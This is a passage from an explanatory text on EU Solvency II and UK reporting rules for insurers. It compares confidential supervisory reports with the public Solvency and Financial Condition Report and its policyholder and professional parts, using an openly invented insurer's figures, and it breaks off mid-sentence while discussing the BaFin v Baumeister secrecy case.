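The closest thing to a gap again concerns third-country branches. They will have to project their liabilities under policies protected by the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which compensates customers of failed firms. Until now they have reported these liabilities only for the current period, and the PRA had seen the amounts change materially from year to year. It first wanted three years of projections but reduced this to one after an objection about the burden, cutting the request from eighteen data points to six.

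Such projections resemble much of what insurers used to write in the RSR. But Articles 307 to 311 never required this figure, and the PRA wanted it for judging branches' reinsurance, so it is weak evidence that abolishing the RSR was a mistake.

The lack of better evidence doesn't prove much either. The PRA made the 2026 changes mainly to fix its templates. A supervisor who needs something that used to be in the RSR can ask the insurer for it, and such requests wouldn't appear in a policy statement. Bad governance can also take more than three years to do visible damage.

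Templates have needed a good deal of maintenance, because they make comparison easier only if all insurers interpret the instructions the same way. The PRA found, for instance, that life insurers were calculating claims management expenses inconsistently, so it changed the definition of claims in one template to exclude those expenses.

### What each choice takes for granted

EU lawmakers knew that the RSR was burdensome but kept it. In the introduction to the amending Directive, the European Parliament and Council state that supervisors should be "entitled to receive" a regular narrative report from every insurer. To reduce duplication, they let a group, under certain conditions, cover itself and its subsidiaries in one report, and the Commission shortened the contents. Lawmakers did little to make the reports more timely, and small insurers may now report less often than before.

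Britain's decision works only if the PRA can get the same information in other ways and knows when to ask for it. That is plausible for a single regulator that writes its own reporting rules. For example, its consultation on the branch projections closed in March 2026, and the new requirement applies from the end of that year. In the EU, EIOPA has to draft a change to a template and the Commission has to adopt it, and the change then has to suit some thirty national authorities whose practices differ. A general narrative is more valuable there because it gives each authority a minimum of information even if nobody foresaw the right question.

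The EU's choice depends on supervisors reading the reports they receive. The PRA's experience and EIOPA's promise of guidance on mandatory assessment both give reason to doubt that they will. The right to a report every three years is of little use to an authority that always reads something else first.

The catch-all requirement to report any other material information is probably the hardest part of the RSR to replace, because templates have no row for a problem nobody anticipated. British insurers still have a general duty to be open with the PRA and to disclose what it would reasonably expect to know. But that duty has no set date, whereas managers preparing an RSR must consider at a set time what they haven't yet told their supervisor.

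## The public Solvency and Financial Condition Report and its two readerships

The Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR) is an insurer's annual public report, unlike the ORSA supervisory report and the RSR, which are confidential. A pensioner might read it to find out whether the company can keep paying her, and a bond analyst to find out why its capital ratio fell. So far both have had to use the same document, but starting with the report on the 2027 financial year, insurers will write a separate part for each kind of reader.

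### The present report

The SFCR for 2026 still has the old structure. It opens with a summary, followed by five chapters on the same subjects as the RSR:

- Business and performance covers what the insurer sells and where, who owns large stakes in it, and how its underwriting and investments did over the year.
- System of governance covers the board, the key functions, pay policy, risk management and outsourcing.
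- Risk profile goes through underwriting, market, credit, liquidity and operational risk, and includes the results of stress tests.
- Valuation explains how the insurer values its assets and liabilities for solvency purposes, and why the figures differ from those in its annual accounts.
- Capital management gives the own funds, the SCR, the MCR and any breach of either requirement.

The insurer also publishes some of its quantitative templates with the report.

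The invented insurer from the earlier examples would state its coverage ratio of 160% in its SFCR. In the capital chapter, it would include the €100 million subordinated bond among its own funds. In the risk chapter, it would describe its large holding of one government's bonds, because insurers must disclose material concentrations of risk. It probably wouldn't mention that it intends to repay the subordinated bond in 2029, because that isn't a specific item on the public list.

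The old rules serve policyholders mainly through the summary, which must be clear, concise and understandable to them and must highlight material changes in each of the five subjects. The rules don't set a maximum length or list required figures, so one insurer can put its coverage ratio in the first line while another leaves it to the last chapter, which a customer may never reach.

### Five pages for policyholders

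In the new Article 51 of the Directive, the European Parliament and Council require insurers to divide the report into two clearly identified parts and publish them together. One part is for policyholders and beneficiaries (the people who receive the payout, such as a life insurance policyholder's widow), and the other is for market professionals. The European Commission set the detailed contents of both parts in Articles 290 to 297a of the amended Delegated Regulation.

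The policyholder part can't exceed five pages. When it adopted the rules, the European Commission said it wanted this part to be "concise, accessible and easily understandable by a layperson". It starts with a notice that customers can ask for it in the official language of the EU country where they live, if the insurer operates there. If no translation is online, the insurer has ten working days to send one. The insurer may use machine translation as long as it tells the customer. It doesn't need a certified translation, because the Commission thought that would cost too much.

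In the next section, on the business, the insurer names its supervisor and large shareholders, describes any event during the year that materially affected its risks, and gives clear and simple information on its underwriting and investment results.

The section on capital and risk is the most useful one for a customer worried about getting paid. The insurer reports its SCR, its MCR, the own funds that cover them and the coverage ratios there, at the end of both the reporting year and the year before. It also describes its material risks, including sustainability risks, how they changed over the year and what it does to reduce them.

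Two years of figures show how an insurer's solvency changed but not why. Suppose the invented insurer had own funds of €462 million and an SCR of €280 million at the end of 2026, and the €480 million and €300 million used earlier at the end of 2027. Its ratio fell from 165% to 160% even though it had €18 million more capital, because its requirement grew faster. A customer who sees only the ratios might think the company had lost money.

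If the insurer fell below either requirement during the year, or is below it at the time of publication, it must tell policyholders when this happened, why, what the consequences were, what it did about it and whether that helped. This duty is slightly broader than the one towards professionals, because the European Commission requires the policyholder part to cover any breach of the SCR, while the professional part must give the period and maximum amount only for significant breaches.

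The policyholder part has no section on governance, so a customer who wants to know how the insurer pays its directors has to look in the other part.

### The prescribed wording

Every insurer will have to explain the SCR and MCR using the same text of about 130 words, which the Commission wrote into Article 292. According to this text, the SCR should allow the insurer to absorb significant unforeseen losses over one year and give policyholders "reasonable assurance" that it will pay them on time. The MCR is a minimum level of security below which own funds should not fall.

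With a common text, customers comparing two insurers don't have to work out whether different explanations mean different things, and an insurer can't describe the requirements in a way that flatters its own position.

But its language isn't very plain. It uses the phrases "going-concern basis" and "winding-up", which many laypeople won't understand. It also leaves out the 99.5% probability behind the SCR, so a reader can't tell how bad a year the insurer should be able to survive, and it doesn't explain that breaching the MCR is much more serious than breaching the SCR. The insurer can add its own explanation if there is space.

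### What market professionals get

The professional part has no page limit. It keeps the old chapters on business, governance and valuation, merges the risk chapter into the one on capital, and adds a chapter on sustainability.

A numerical example shows the difference between the two parts. Suppose the invented insurer uses the volatility adjustment, which lets it discount its liabilities at a higher rate when the extra yield on bonds like those insurers typically hold goes up. This offsets some of the loss from the fall in those bonds' prices. Without the adjustment, the insurer would have own funds of €440 million and an SCR of €310 million. Suppose also that a fall in government bond prices would cost it €45 million without changing its SCR.

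| | Policyholder part | Professional part |
|---|---|---|
| SCR coverage at the end of 2027 | 160% | 160% |
| Quality of own funds | Total only | €380m in Tier 1, €100m in Tier 2 |
| Coverage without the volatility adjustment | Left out | 142% |
| Fall in government bond prices | Risk described in words | Coverage drops to 145% |
| Make-up of the SCR | Total only | Amount for each main type of risk |
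| Insurer's own estimate of the capital it needs | Left out | How it made the estimate, but not necessarily the €360m |

The division of own funds by quality matters because the subordinated bond is debt that the insurer must eventually repay. An analyst can calculate that the coverage ratio would be 127% without it. She still won't know that the insurer intends to repay it in 2029, but she can look up the bond's terms and ask. The bond also counts for much less towards the MCR, because Tier 2 capital can cover at most a fifth of that requirement. If the MCR is €105 million, only €21 million of the bond is eligible.

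In the valuation chapter, the insurer gives the value of its technical provisions for each material line of business. It has to separate the best estimate, which is roughly the expected cost of future payments in today's money, from the risk margin, an extra amount for the cost of holding capital against those obligations. It also describes how uncertain the values are and explains material differences from its annual accounts. A small percentage error in these values can be large relative to the SCR. If an insurer sets aside €2 billion for future claims and the right amount is 3% higher, it is short by €60 million, a fifth of the invented insurer's SCR.

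Insurers with internal models must explain, for each type of risk, how their methods and assumptions differ from the standard formula. Otherwise an analyst couldn't tell whether an insurer's SCR is low because it takes few risks or because its model is generous. Any capital add-on must appear separately from the rest of the SCR, with a short justification.

The rules on sensitivities, such as the bond price example in the table, are less clear. The Directive requires information on risk sensitivity only from insurers that matter to the stability of the financial system. The Commission's more detailed provision has no such restriction. The Directive's list is a minimum, so the Commission may have meant to go further, or it may have assumed that the restriction applied. A medium-sized insurer would be wise to ask its supervisor before dropping the analysis.

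The Commission also dropped the requirement for separate descriptions of internal control, internal audit and the actuarial function in the governance chapter. The chapter still covers the main roles and responsibilities of the key functions, the principles of pay, and material transactions with shareholders and board members. The insurer must also name the companies to which it outsources critical functions and the country where each is located. An analyst who follows several insurers could use this to check whether they all depend on the same provider.

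If the insurer has already published equivalent information, for instance in its annual report, it can link to the relevant section and page instead of repeating it. The link has to work for at least five years. This saves the insurer work, but the analyst may have to consult three documents together.

### The average policyholder

In recital 34 of Directive (EU) 2025/2, the European Parliament and Council explain how they divided the material. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law in which lawmakers give their reasons.) The policyholder part should contain only what the lawmakers expect to be relevant to the decisions of an average policyholder or beneficiary.

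Their example is the effect of the volatility adjustment and similar measures. Insurers must publish what their financial position would be without them, but lawmakers did not assume this would affect an average policyholder's decisions. The 142% in the table therefore belongs only in the professional part.

This seems right for the invented insurer, since most customers would struggle to interpret a second ratio and both figures are comfortably above 100%. It seems less obviously right for an insurer whose ratio would drop from 125% to 90% without the adjustment. That insurer complies with the law, but someone about to hand over her pension savings for thirty years might well want to know how much its solvency depends on the adjustment. Lawmakers excluded this type of information however large the effect, so the insurer would show policyholders only the 125%. It must also include "any other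 material information for policy holders", but the recital makes it hard to argue that this covers the 90%.

The focus on decisions also suits some readers poorly. A pensioner who already receives an annuity usually can't move it to another company, so hardly anything in the report would be relevant to a decision of hers, yet she has more reason than most to care whether the insurer is sound. In practice she loses little, because recitals aren't binding and the mandatory list in Article 292 includes the ratios and the main risks anyway. The insurer has to judge relevance mainly when deciding which risks and events are material and what else to add.

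Putting information in the wrong part of the SFCR does little harm, because the insurer publishes both parts together. A reader who doesn't find a figure in the policyholder part can, with some effort, find it in the other. The division between the SFCR and the confidential reports matters much more, because outsiders can't read the confidential reports at all.

### Five pages, with nothing left out

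Article 292(5) contains two rules that can conflict. The European Commission limits the policyholder part to five pages, but also requires that keeping to the limit not result in "an omission or the abridgement" of the relevant information.

Most insurers should manage both. Five pages hold perhaps 2,500 words, and the prescribed text takes up about 130 of them. The figures fit in a small table. An insurer in an ordinary year would have plenty of room left to describe its risks and results.

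The difficulty arises in a bad year. If a storm and the failure of a reinsurer push an insurer below its SCR in March, and it recovers in September after selling a subsidiary and raising new capital, it has to explain the breach, its causes and consequences, each remedial measure and its effects, and the changes in its risks. Such an insurer needs the most space in its report, and its customers have the strongest interest in a full explanation.

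The insurer can't easily move the extra material elsewhere. The policyholder part must contain the information in Article 292, so putting it only in the professional part would be an omission. The general permission to link to other public reports applies only to the professional part. Article 292 sets no font size, so the insurer could use smaller type, but this would defeat the purpose of a report that laypeople can read.

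The insurer should probably write more concisely but keep every required point. Even this reading fits the word "abridgement" a little awkwardly, because a concise account of a long story is an abridgement of it. If five pages aren't enough, the rule on abridgement should prevail over the page limit, since the Commission added it specifically to qualify that limit. A supervisor would also struggle to justify a penalty for a sixth page that explains why the insurer ran short of capital. Still, the text doesn't expressly allow a sixth page, and a cautious lawyer might advise cutting the explanation instead.

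### The industry's shorter alternative

Insurance Europe has proposed a simpler public report, with a short section for policyholders and an annex of data. This would remove most of the prose written for professionals. The case for it is that analysts mainly want numbers they can put into a spreadsheet, the annual accounts already cover some of the other content, and writing and checking the text takes work every year. There is little good evidence on how many people read these reports.

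Data alone would leave gaps, however. The templates would show that the invented insurer's SCR rose by €20 million, but not that the cause was its expansion into commercial property insurance. An analyst could see the output of an internal model without learning how its assumptions differ from those of the standard formula. One of the original purposes of the public report was to help investors put pressure on weak insurers, and for that they need to know why a ratio is falling as well as by how much.

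The European Parliament and Council kept the professional part because they considered that specialised analysts have different needs from policyholders and require detailed information on governance, technical provisions and the solvency position. They also wanted the effect of the volatility adjustment and similar measures to remain public, though they thought this information unsuitable for the policyholder part. A report with only a lay section and an annex could include the figure in the annex but would have no obvious place to explain it.

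They accepted something close to the industry's model for small and non-complex undertakings. These insurers may limit the professional part to data if they publish a full report every three years, but they must still write the policyholder part each year. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, may leave out the policyholder part, and captives that meet certain conditions may publish only data.

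This compromise is reasonable for a small insurer whose business changes slowly. It works less well if something goes wrong soon after a full report, because analysts may have to wait almost three years for the next detailed explanation. Customers would get one sooner if the insurer breached a capital requirement, because the policyholder part has to cover such breaches every year.

Another way to save work would be to publish every insurer's public templates in one place. Insurance Europe supported this in principle in its response to EIOPA's consultation, because companies might then not have to publish the tables individually. Readers might benefit even more, since someone comparing forty insurers currently has to visit forty websites and could instead download all the figures together.

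Groups that speak for ordinary savers also care about the professional part. BETTER FINANCE (2026), which represents individual investors and users of financial services, objected when EIOPA proposed to delete a guideline on how insurers should group their assets into classes. EIOPA considered Article 296 of the Delegated Regulation clear enough without the guideline, and BETTER FINANCE disagreed. EIOPA seems to have the better argument, since the amended article requires insurers to use the same classes as in their solvency balance sheet. The objection still shows that the professional part is useful to more than banks and fund managers. Few savers will read a chapter on asset valuation, but an organisation that reads it on their behalf can warn them about what it finds.

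## How a piece of information is assigned to an audience

The Commission wrote one list of contents for the public report and another for the RSR, and an insurer mostly looks up where a fact belongs. Solvency II contains no general principle for deciding which facts about an insurer the public may read and which are for the supervisor alone, but the lists follow a few patterns. These patterns matter when a fact seems to belong on both lists or on neither. Unless otherwise noted, the details below describe the amended rules, which apply to reports on 2027 and later years.

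### The supervisor gets the public report too

The layers are nested, because under Article 304 the supervisor receives the SFCR as well as the confidential reports. The European Commission also requires the insurer to submit any later update of the SFCR and, if the SFCR links to the insurer's annual report, the linked information.

Nesting means the RSR can be shorter. In the old RSR, for example, the insurer had to break its SCR down by type of risk. The amended RSR omits this breakdown because the supervisor can find it in the professional part of the SFCR. The drawback is that the RSR alone no longer gives the complete picture that CEIOPS wanted in 2009. EIOPA's *Final report on revised Guidelines on reporting and public disclosure* (2026) describes the RSR as complementary to the SFCR, so a supervisor has to read them together.

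This causes a problem for the EU branch of an insurer based outside the EU, say in New York. Such a branch doesn't have to publish an SFCR, so its RSR has nothing to complement. EIOPA therefore applies its guidelines on the contents of both reports to the branch's RSR. The supervisor still gets all the information, but the branch's customers have no public report on it.

### Material to whom

Insurers can leave immaterial details out of these reports, and whether a detail is material depends on the reader. A detail is material for the RSR if it could influence the supervisor (Article 305), and for the SFCR if it could influence the users of that report (Article 291). A gap in the claims data behind an insurer's technical provisions might matter a great deal to a supervisor, who can order the insurer to fix it, but hardly at all to a customer.

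However, the European Commission counts supervisors among the users of the public report. Read literally, this makes anything that could influence the supervisor material for the SFCR as well. In the professional part, the chapters on business, governance, valuation and capital each end with a catch-all for any other material information. In the earlier example, auditors found that an insurer was setting aside too little for injury claims. That finding could influence the supervisor, so the insurer would have to publish it. By the same argument, nearly everything in the RSR would become public.

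The Commission can hardly have intended this, since it would make a confidential report pointless. A better reading is that the lists determine which report information goes in, and materiality determines how much of it the insurer must include. Article 291 gives this reading some support, because it applies the materiality test to information "to be disclosed" in the SFCR. So does the Commission's decision to assign audit findings to the RSR. On this reading, materiality affects the division between the reports less than the two definitions suggest. It matters most for facts on neither list, which the catch-alls are meant to cover.

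### Results and plans

The public mostly learns what has already happened, such as last year's underwriting and investment results, which are in the SFCR. The supervisor also learns the insurer's projections and plans, which are mostly in the RSR. These are probably kept confidential because competitors could exploit an insurer's plans, and because managers who had to publish their forecasts would make them vaguer or more optimistic.

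A fact can move from the supervisory report to the public one over time. The invented insurer intends to repay its €100 million subordinated bond in 2029. If it submits an RSR for 2027, it has to include that intention, and its supervisor will know by May 2028. After the repayment, the insurer has to publish the redeemed amount in its SFCR for 2029, which comes out in 2030. Unless the insurer announces its plans earlier, readers of the public report learn of the repayment roughly two years after the supervisor does.

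There are exceptions in both directions. An insurer must publish some information about the future, such as the measurable targets in its plan for sustainability risks. It reports some past events only to the supervisor, including material failures of its internal controls.

Stress tests are the hardest to assign to an audience. The European Commission requires insurers to publish a sensitivity analysis for material risks, but assigns stress tests and scenario analyses to the confidential reports. The articles on the two reports don't explain the difference. A sensitivity analysis usually changes one thing, such as bond prices, and a scenario analysis changes several at once, but an insurer could describe many calculations as either. The invented insurer could publish the fall in bond prices that cuts its coverage ratio to 145% and tell only its supervisor about the harsher test that cuts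 it to 130%. Both figures would be correct, but an analyst who saw only the first might think the company safer than its own managers do.

### More detail for the supervisor

Where both reports cover a subject, the supervisor usually gets the finer breakdown. For example, insurers count as capital some of the profit they expect to make on premiums that existing customers haven't paid yet. They publish the total in the SFCR and break it down by line of business in the RSR. A total of €40 million might consist of €55 million from life policies and an expected loss of €15 million on disability cover, and only the supervisor would see the loss.

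EIOPA's guidelines follow the same pattern. An insurer should list its material related companies in the SFCR, with the country and ownership share of each. In the RSR it should list all related companies and branches, and give its number of employees. It should also tell the supervisor about significant deficiencies in the data behind its technical provisions, but describe to the public how uncertain the resulting values are.

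The confidential supervisory report (RSR) is usually more detailed than the public report (SFCR), but outsourcing is an exception. An insurer has to publish the name and country of each company that performs a critical function for it. In the RSR, it describes its outsourcing policy and lists the people at the provider who are responsible for key functions such as internal audit. Under the old rules, the European Commission also required the RSR to include the reasons for outsourcing and evidence of proper oversight. A supervisor who read only the new RSR might not learn which company runs the insurer's computer systems, but this does little harm because the supervisor also has the SFCR.

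### Withholding something from the public report

Under Article 53 of the Directive, which EIOPA's *Report on solvency and financial condition* reproduces, the supervisor must let an insurer withhold information that is on the public list if publishing it would give competitors a significant undue advantage, or if the insurer owes secrecy to a policyholder or business partner. The insurer must then state in its SFCR that it has withheld something and give the reasons. It must also include the information in its RSR, which is confidential, so the supervisor still receives it.

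Readers of the SFCR can therefore tell that something is missing. They get no such warning about items that are only on the RSR list, because an insurer needs no permission to leave those out of the SFCR. The warning can also reveal information, such as the existence of a reinsurance contract worth asking about when the insurer has withheld its details for reasons of secrecy.

In the current text, Article 53 doesn't apply to the information on capital management in Article 51(1)(e), so an insurer can't get permission to withhold its own funds, its capital requirements or a breach of those requirements. Under Article 299 of the Delegated Regulation, which appears in EIOPA's *Solvency and financial condition report*, a permission is valid only as long as the reason for it exists, and the insurer must notify the supervisor as soon as the reason ends. For example, a permission based on a secrecy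 clause that expires in June 2028 ends then. Article 299 doesn't require the insurer to reissue a report it has already published, so the missing item would normally first appear in the next SFCR.

An insurer could try to avoid publishing information by agreeing to secrecy clauses in its contracts. The current guidelines tell insurers not to accept confidentiality obligations that cover information they have to publish. In 2018 someone asked EIOPA to delete this guideline because it seemed to contradict Article 53. EIOPA answered that the aim was to stop insurers from agreeing to such clauses in advance to avoid disclosure, and that insurers need the supervisor's permission to withhold information in any case.

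EIOPA has deleted the guideline with effect from 30 January 2027 because it considers Articles 53(1) and 299 clear enough. They are clear about the need for permission, but neither mentions clauses that an insurer signs to avoid disclosure. EIOPA says it doesn't mean to lower supervisors' expectations, so a supervisor will probably still object to a clause that was obviously signed for that purpose. But the insurer could reply that Article 53 obliges the supervisor to grant permission whenever a secrecy obligation exists, and the supervisor will have no guideline to cite in response.

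The duty to put withheld information in the RSR works less well when no RSR is due. An insurer that submits a full report in spring 2028 and gets permission to withhold something in 2029 may not write another until 2031. In the meantime it must report material changes, which might not include the withheld item. But the supervisor will normally have seen the item when deciding on the request.

The duty also has a small gap. It covers information from Articles 293 to 297, as it did under the old rules, but the European Commission has since added Article 297a on sustainability. If a supervisor lets an insurer withhold a target for reducing its coal investments because competitors could exploit it, the insurer has no express duty to put the target in its RSR. This looks like an oversight, and the supervisor can still ask for the target.

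### A shared outline

Until the new rules apply, the SFCR and the RSR have the same table of contents, which the European Commission set out in Annex XX of the Delegated Regulation. It has a summary and five chapters divided into numbered sections. Credit risk, for instance, is section C.3 in both reports, so a supervisor can compare the two sections to see what the insurer told the public and what it added in confidence.

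Some users of the public report thought this convenience disadvantaged them. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on proposals for Solvency II 2020 Review* (2019) records a complaint about recital 112 of the Delegated Regulation, which links the structure of the public report to that of the RSR. The link ties the public's information needs to those of supervisors, who care about subjects such as governance and risk management that may not interest other readers. The proposed remedy was to stop treating supervisors as an audience for the public report, so that insurers could design it for other readers.

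Another comment was that public reports averaged more than 100 pages, cost millions of euros in total and had few readers. EIOPA agreed that the structure led to duplication, but also blamed insurers for repeating legal requirements instead of writing about their own business.

The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation of 29 October 2025* (2026) shows that the amended annex now has separate outlines for the public report and the supervisory report, though they remain very similar. Both outlines put own funds in section D.1 and risk mitigation in section D.6. The part of the public report for policyholders no longer follows the supervisory outline, but the part for professionals mostly still does.

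The proposed remedy would have had drawbacks missing from the complaint. The RSR can be short because the supervisor also reads the SFCR. If insurers wrote the SFCR without the supervisor in mind and dropped most of the governance chapter, they would have to put that material back in the RSR. The public would get a more readable report, but outsiders would lose access to the moved material, and insurers would save less work than they might expect.

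### Less repetition from 2027

The European Commission has removed some of the overlap between the RSR and the ORSA supervisory report. Under the amended Article 311, an insurer needs to include the following in its RSR only if the same information isn't in the ORSA supervisory report:

- how it expects its SCR and MCR to develop over its planning period;
- material risks that the SCR calculation doesn't capture and that the insurer hasn't already covered elsewhere in that part of the RSR;
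- its stress tests and scenario analyses, with their methods and assumptions;
- any reasonably foreseeable risk of breaching a capital requirement, and its plans for avoiding a breach.

The Commission also dropped the summary at the start of the RSR, which had to include information on the ORSA. For other overlaps, the insurer can refer to a document that the supervisor already has or that is public. EIOPA expects the reference to lead to the relevant information, so citing the annual report as a whole isn't enough.

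An insurer can save work by leaving its projected SCR out of the RSR if the ORSA report contains it, but there is no such exemption for its projected own funds. The supervisor may then have to take the two figures needed to calculate a future coverage ratio from different documents.

After the repayment and the expansion into commercial property insurance, the invented insurer expects own funds of €380 million and an SCR of €340 million, a ratio of 112%. If it finished its last ORSA before it decided to expand, the ORSA report might still project an SCR of €300 million. A supervisor who combined that figure with the own funds in the RSR would get 127%. The exemption shouldn't apply, because an outdated projection isn't the same information. But the insurer has to notice the difference, and different departments may write the two reports.

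The amended rules reduce what insurers must say about their ORSA in the public report. Barnett Waddingham's *SFCR* (2017), a British consultancy's review of the first public reports, summarises what the old Article 294, on governance, required. Insurers had to describe the process and how it fits into the company's decisions, say how often they review and approve the assessment, and explain how they determined their own solvency needs. The amended Article 294 doesn't mention the ORSA. Article 297, in the chapter on capital and risk, still requires the explanation of solvency needs. The description of the process is now required only in the RSR, and neither report has a specific requirement to state how often the assessment is reviewed and approved.

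The public probably loses little, because most of the descriptions were thin. In 10% of the reports Barnett Waddingham reviewed, the insurer didn't cover how the ORSA influences important decisions, and most of the other insurers stated little more than that it does. A few described what they had done during the year because of the ORSA, and losing those descriptions does matter. The Commission kept only the explanation of how insurers determined their solvency needs, which fewer than half of them had provided.

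### Ten items by audience

The table shows how the amended rules divide some common items. The supervisor also receives everything in the two middle columns.

| Item | Policyholder part | Professional part | Only for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the SCR | Ratio for this year and last | Ratio for this year | Expected own funds and SCR |
| Own funds | Total | Amount in each tier, significant changes | Terms of the main items, plans to repay or raise capital |
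| Underwriting | Simple overall result | Overall result compared with last year | Analysis and projections |
| Expected profit in future premiums | Left out | Total | Amount for each line of business |
| Risk concentrations | Covered if among the material risks | Description of material ones | Future ones, and how the insurer will manage them |
| Reinsurance | Description as a way of reducing risk | Description, including amounts recoverable | Material contracts under consideration |
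| Insurer's own estimate of the capital it needs | Left out | How it made the estimate | The estimate and a comparison with own funds |
| ORSA process | Left out | Left out | Description |
| Internal audit | Left out | Left out | Material findings and the action taken |
| Board pay | Left out | Principles and performance criteria | What members are entitled to |

The columns show minimum requirements, and an insurer can publish more. Some information in the last column may also become public in another way, for instance because company law requires a listed insurer to publish its directors' pay.

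### One reinsurer in every document

Suppose the invented insurer buys most of its storm cover from a single reinsurer. It expects to recover €150 million from reinsurers for claims that have already happened, including €120 million from that one company. This reliance is a material risk because a bad storm could hurt both companies at once.

A policyholder would read about this in general terms. The insurer might write that it depends heavily on one reinsurer for storm damage and would lose more if that company failed, but it doesn't have to name the reinsurer or give an amount.

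In the professional part, an analyst would find a description of the concentration, the reinsurance and the amounts recoverable. She would also find the €150 million in the balance sheet, which insurers publish in a standard template under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/895* (2023). But the list of contents doesn't expressly require the reinsurer's name or its 80% share, so she might not be able to tell whether "heavily" means half the total or nearly all of it.

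In the RSR, the insurer must also explain how it will manage the concentration. If it is considering a second reinsurer from 2029, it must describe the proposed contract, the reasons for it and its likely effect. EIOPA also expects it to report how reinsurance affected its underwriting results, and whether the reduction in its SCR is in proportion to the risk it has really passed on. The last point matters because, according to the European Commission, some reinsurance contracts cover only the extreme events in the standard formula and give little protection against more likely, moderate ones. Such a contract can lower the SCR a lot without making the insurer much safer.

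The ORSA supervisory report would show what happens if the reinsurer fails. If the reinsurer pays only half of what it owes, the insurer loses €60 million and its own funds fall from €480 million to €420 million. Without the cover, its SCR rises from €300 million to €350 million, so its coverage ratio falls from 160% to 120%. If the insurer's own estimate of the capital it needs also rises by €50 million, to €410 million, its own funds are only €10 million above that estimate. The supervisor would get these results along with the assumptions behind them, such as the 50% recovery, and could ask what happens if the reinsurer pays nothing.

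The insurer also reports on its reinsurance in the confidential templates. One of these, S.30.03, has a field for the type of model behind the cover. An insurer that chooses "Other" should explain the model in its RSR, since the code doesn't describe it.

The contract might also contain a secrecy clause that covers the insurer's dependence on the reinsurer. The insurer could then ask for permission to leave the concentration out of its SFCR. If it received permission, it could state the omission and the reason for it in the SFCR, and describe the concentration in its RSR. The permission would end if the reinsurer later released the insurer from the clause.

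### Where the division works badly

The rules are weakest when a forecast would matter to the public. The invented insurer expects its coverage ratio to fall from 160% to 112%, but the public would see only the 160%. Someone about to buy an annuity from it in 2028 would surely want to know about the expected fall, and so would an investor thinking of lending it money.

The insurer probably does not have to publish the forecast. The European Commission put projections of own funds and capital requirements on the list for the supervisory report and left them off the list for the public report. There is a reasonable argument for publication, because Article 297 has a catch-all for any other material information on capital management, with no exception for information about the future, and under Article 291 information is material if it could influence the report's users. But if the catch-all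 could override the Commission's choice, insurers would have to publish most of their confidential forecasts, because the important ones are all likely to influence some users.

This result is hardest to defend when the forecast is bad. If the insurer expected its ratio to fall to 95%, it would have to tell its supervisor about the danger and its plans for avoiding a breach, but it could keep selling annuities to people who knew nothing about the forecast. Secrecy would still have some merit, because customers who read the forecast might cancel their policies and help make it come true, while the supervisor might be able to get the problem fixed quietly. But people who become customers in the meantime take on a risk that the insurer knows about and has not disclosed to them.

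Insurers must update the SFCR after a major development that significantly affects its relevance. A forecast of 95% might qualify, but the rule is too vague to rely on, and in 2019 EIOPA asked for better guidance on what "any major development" means. A narrower duty to publish decisions that the board has already taken, such as repaying the bond without replacing it, might work better. Insurers could keep their forecasts confidential, and an analyst could work out the effect of the decisions on the ratio.

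The rules can also leave people unaware of past events that affected them. Suppose a software error caused an insurer to underpay 40,000 claims by an average of €50. The €2 million total is trivial compared with own funds of €480 million, so the error may not count as an event with a material impact on the company. If it is a material failure of internal control, it belongs in the RSR, so the supervisor would learn about it, but the customers might not unless the insurer or the supervisor chose to tell them.

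Finally, the public can't easily see when many insurers depend on the same reinsurer. If twelve insurers each report relying heavily on one unnamed reinsurer, a reader can't tell whether they all mean the same one. Outsourcing doesn't have this problem, because insurers have to name their providers. The European Commission also requires insurers to name certain counterparties that have promised them capital in an emergency, unless disclosure is legally impossible or impracticable or the counterparty isn't material. The Commission could apply the same rule and exceptions to reinsurers.

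## Secrecy, audit and supervisory checks

The invented insurer has told its supervisor that it intends to repay a €100 million bond without replacing it, that it may change its storm reinsurance, and that it thinks it needs €360 million of capital. If competitors could get this information from the supervisor, the insurer would have good reason to tell the supervisor less. Solvency II therefore binds supervisors to secrecy. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the confidential reports agree with the public one. The insurer's board, the supervisor and, to a limited extent, an auditor must do that instead.

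### The duty of secrecy

Under Article 64 of the Directive, everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor, as well as the auditors and experts who act for it, must not pass on confidential information to anyone, except in a summary that doesn't identify individual insurers. A supervisor could announce that nine insurers expect to fall below their SCR within three years, but it couldn't name them.

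Criminal law takes precedence over the duty of secrecy. If an insurer is bankrupt or in compulsory liquidation, confidential information may also be disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings, unless it concerns third parties who tried to rescue the company. If the invented insurer went bankrupt, a creditor suing over its losses might see the insurer's old ORSA reports, but not a competitor's confidential offer to buy the insurer.

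Articles 65 to 70 let a supervisor share information with other authorities:

| Recipient | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Supervisors in other EU countries | They must keep it secret too |
| EIOPA | It needs the information for its duties |
| Authorities outside the EU | Equivalent secrecy guarantees, and consent from the EU country where the information originated |
| Bank and market supervisors, liquidators, auditors of insurers' accounts | They must keep it secret too |
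| Investigators of company law breaches | National law must allow it |
| Ministries responsible for financial legislation | National law must allow it, and supervision must require it |
| Central banks and the European Systemic Risk Board | They need the information for their tasks |
| Tax authorities in the same country (from 30 January 2027) | National law must allow it |

The European Parliament and Council have also added a paragraph to Article 64 that, from 30 January 2027, lets supervisors publish the results of certain stress tests. It overrides the rule against identifying individual insurers, so it seems to let them name companies when they do. But it covers only tests that supervisors require or EIOPA organises. The harsh scenario in the invented insurer's ORSA, which cuts its coverage ratio to 130%, stays confidential unless the supervisor orders a similar test and publishes the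 result.

### BaFin v Baumeister

The Directive doesn't define "confidential information". The leading case on the phrase comes from securities law and involved Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment company that ran a Ponzi scheme and became insolvent in 2005. Ewald Baumeister, who had lost money in the scheme, asked the German financial supervisor, BaFin, for a special audit report on Phoenix, reports by the company's auditors, and BaFin's internal papers and correspondence.

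BaFin refused. In 2008 a Frankfurt court ordered it to hand over the documents, except those that contained trade secrets or concerned the British regulator. A higher court ruled in 2013 that BaFin could withhold only trade secrets and other people's personal data, and had to identify the trade secrets case by case. BaFin appealed again, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the EU Court of Justice what the secrecy rule in the 2004 directive on securities markets protected.

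Yves Bot, the Advocate General who advised the Court, thought it protected all information about a supervised company that the supervisor had received or written, according to Agence Europe's *Advocate General clarifies financial information protected by business secrecy*. The Court disagreed. Under its judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Ewald Baumeister* (2018), information is confidential only if it meets both of these conditions:

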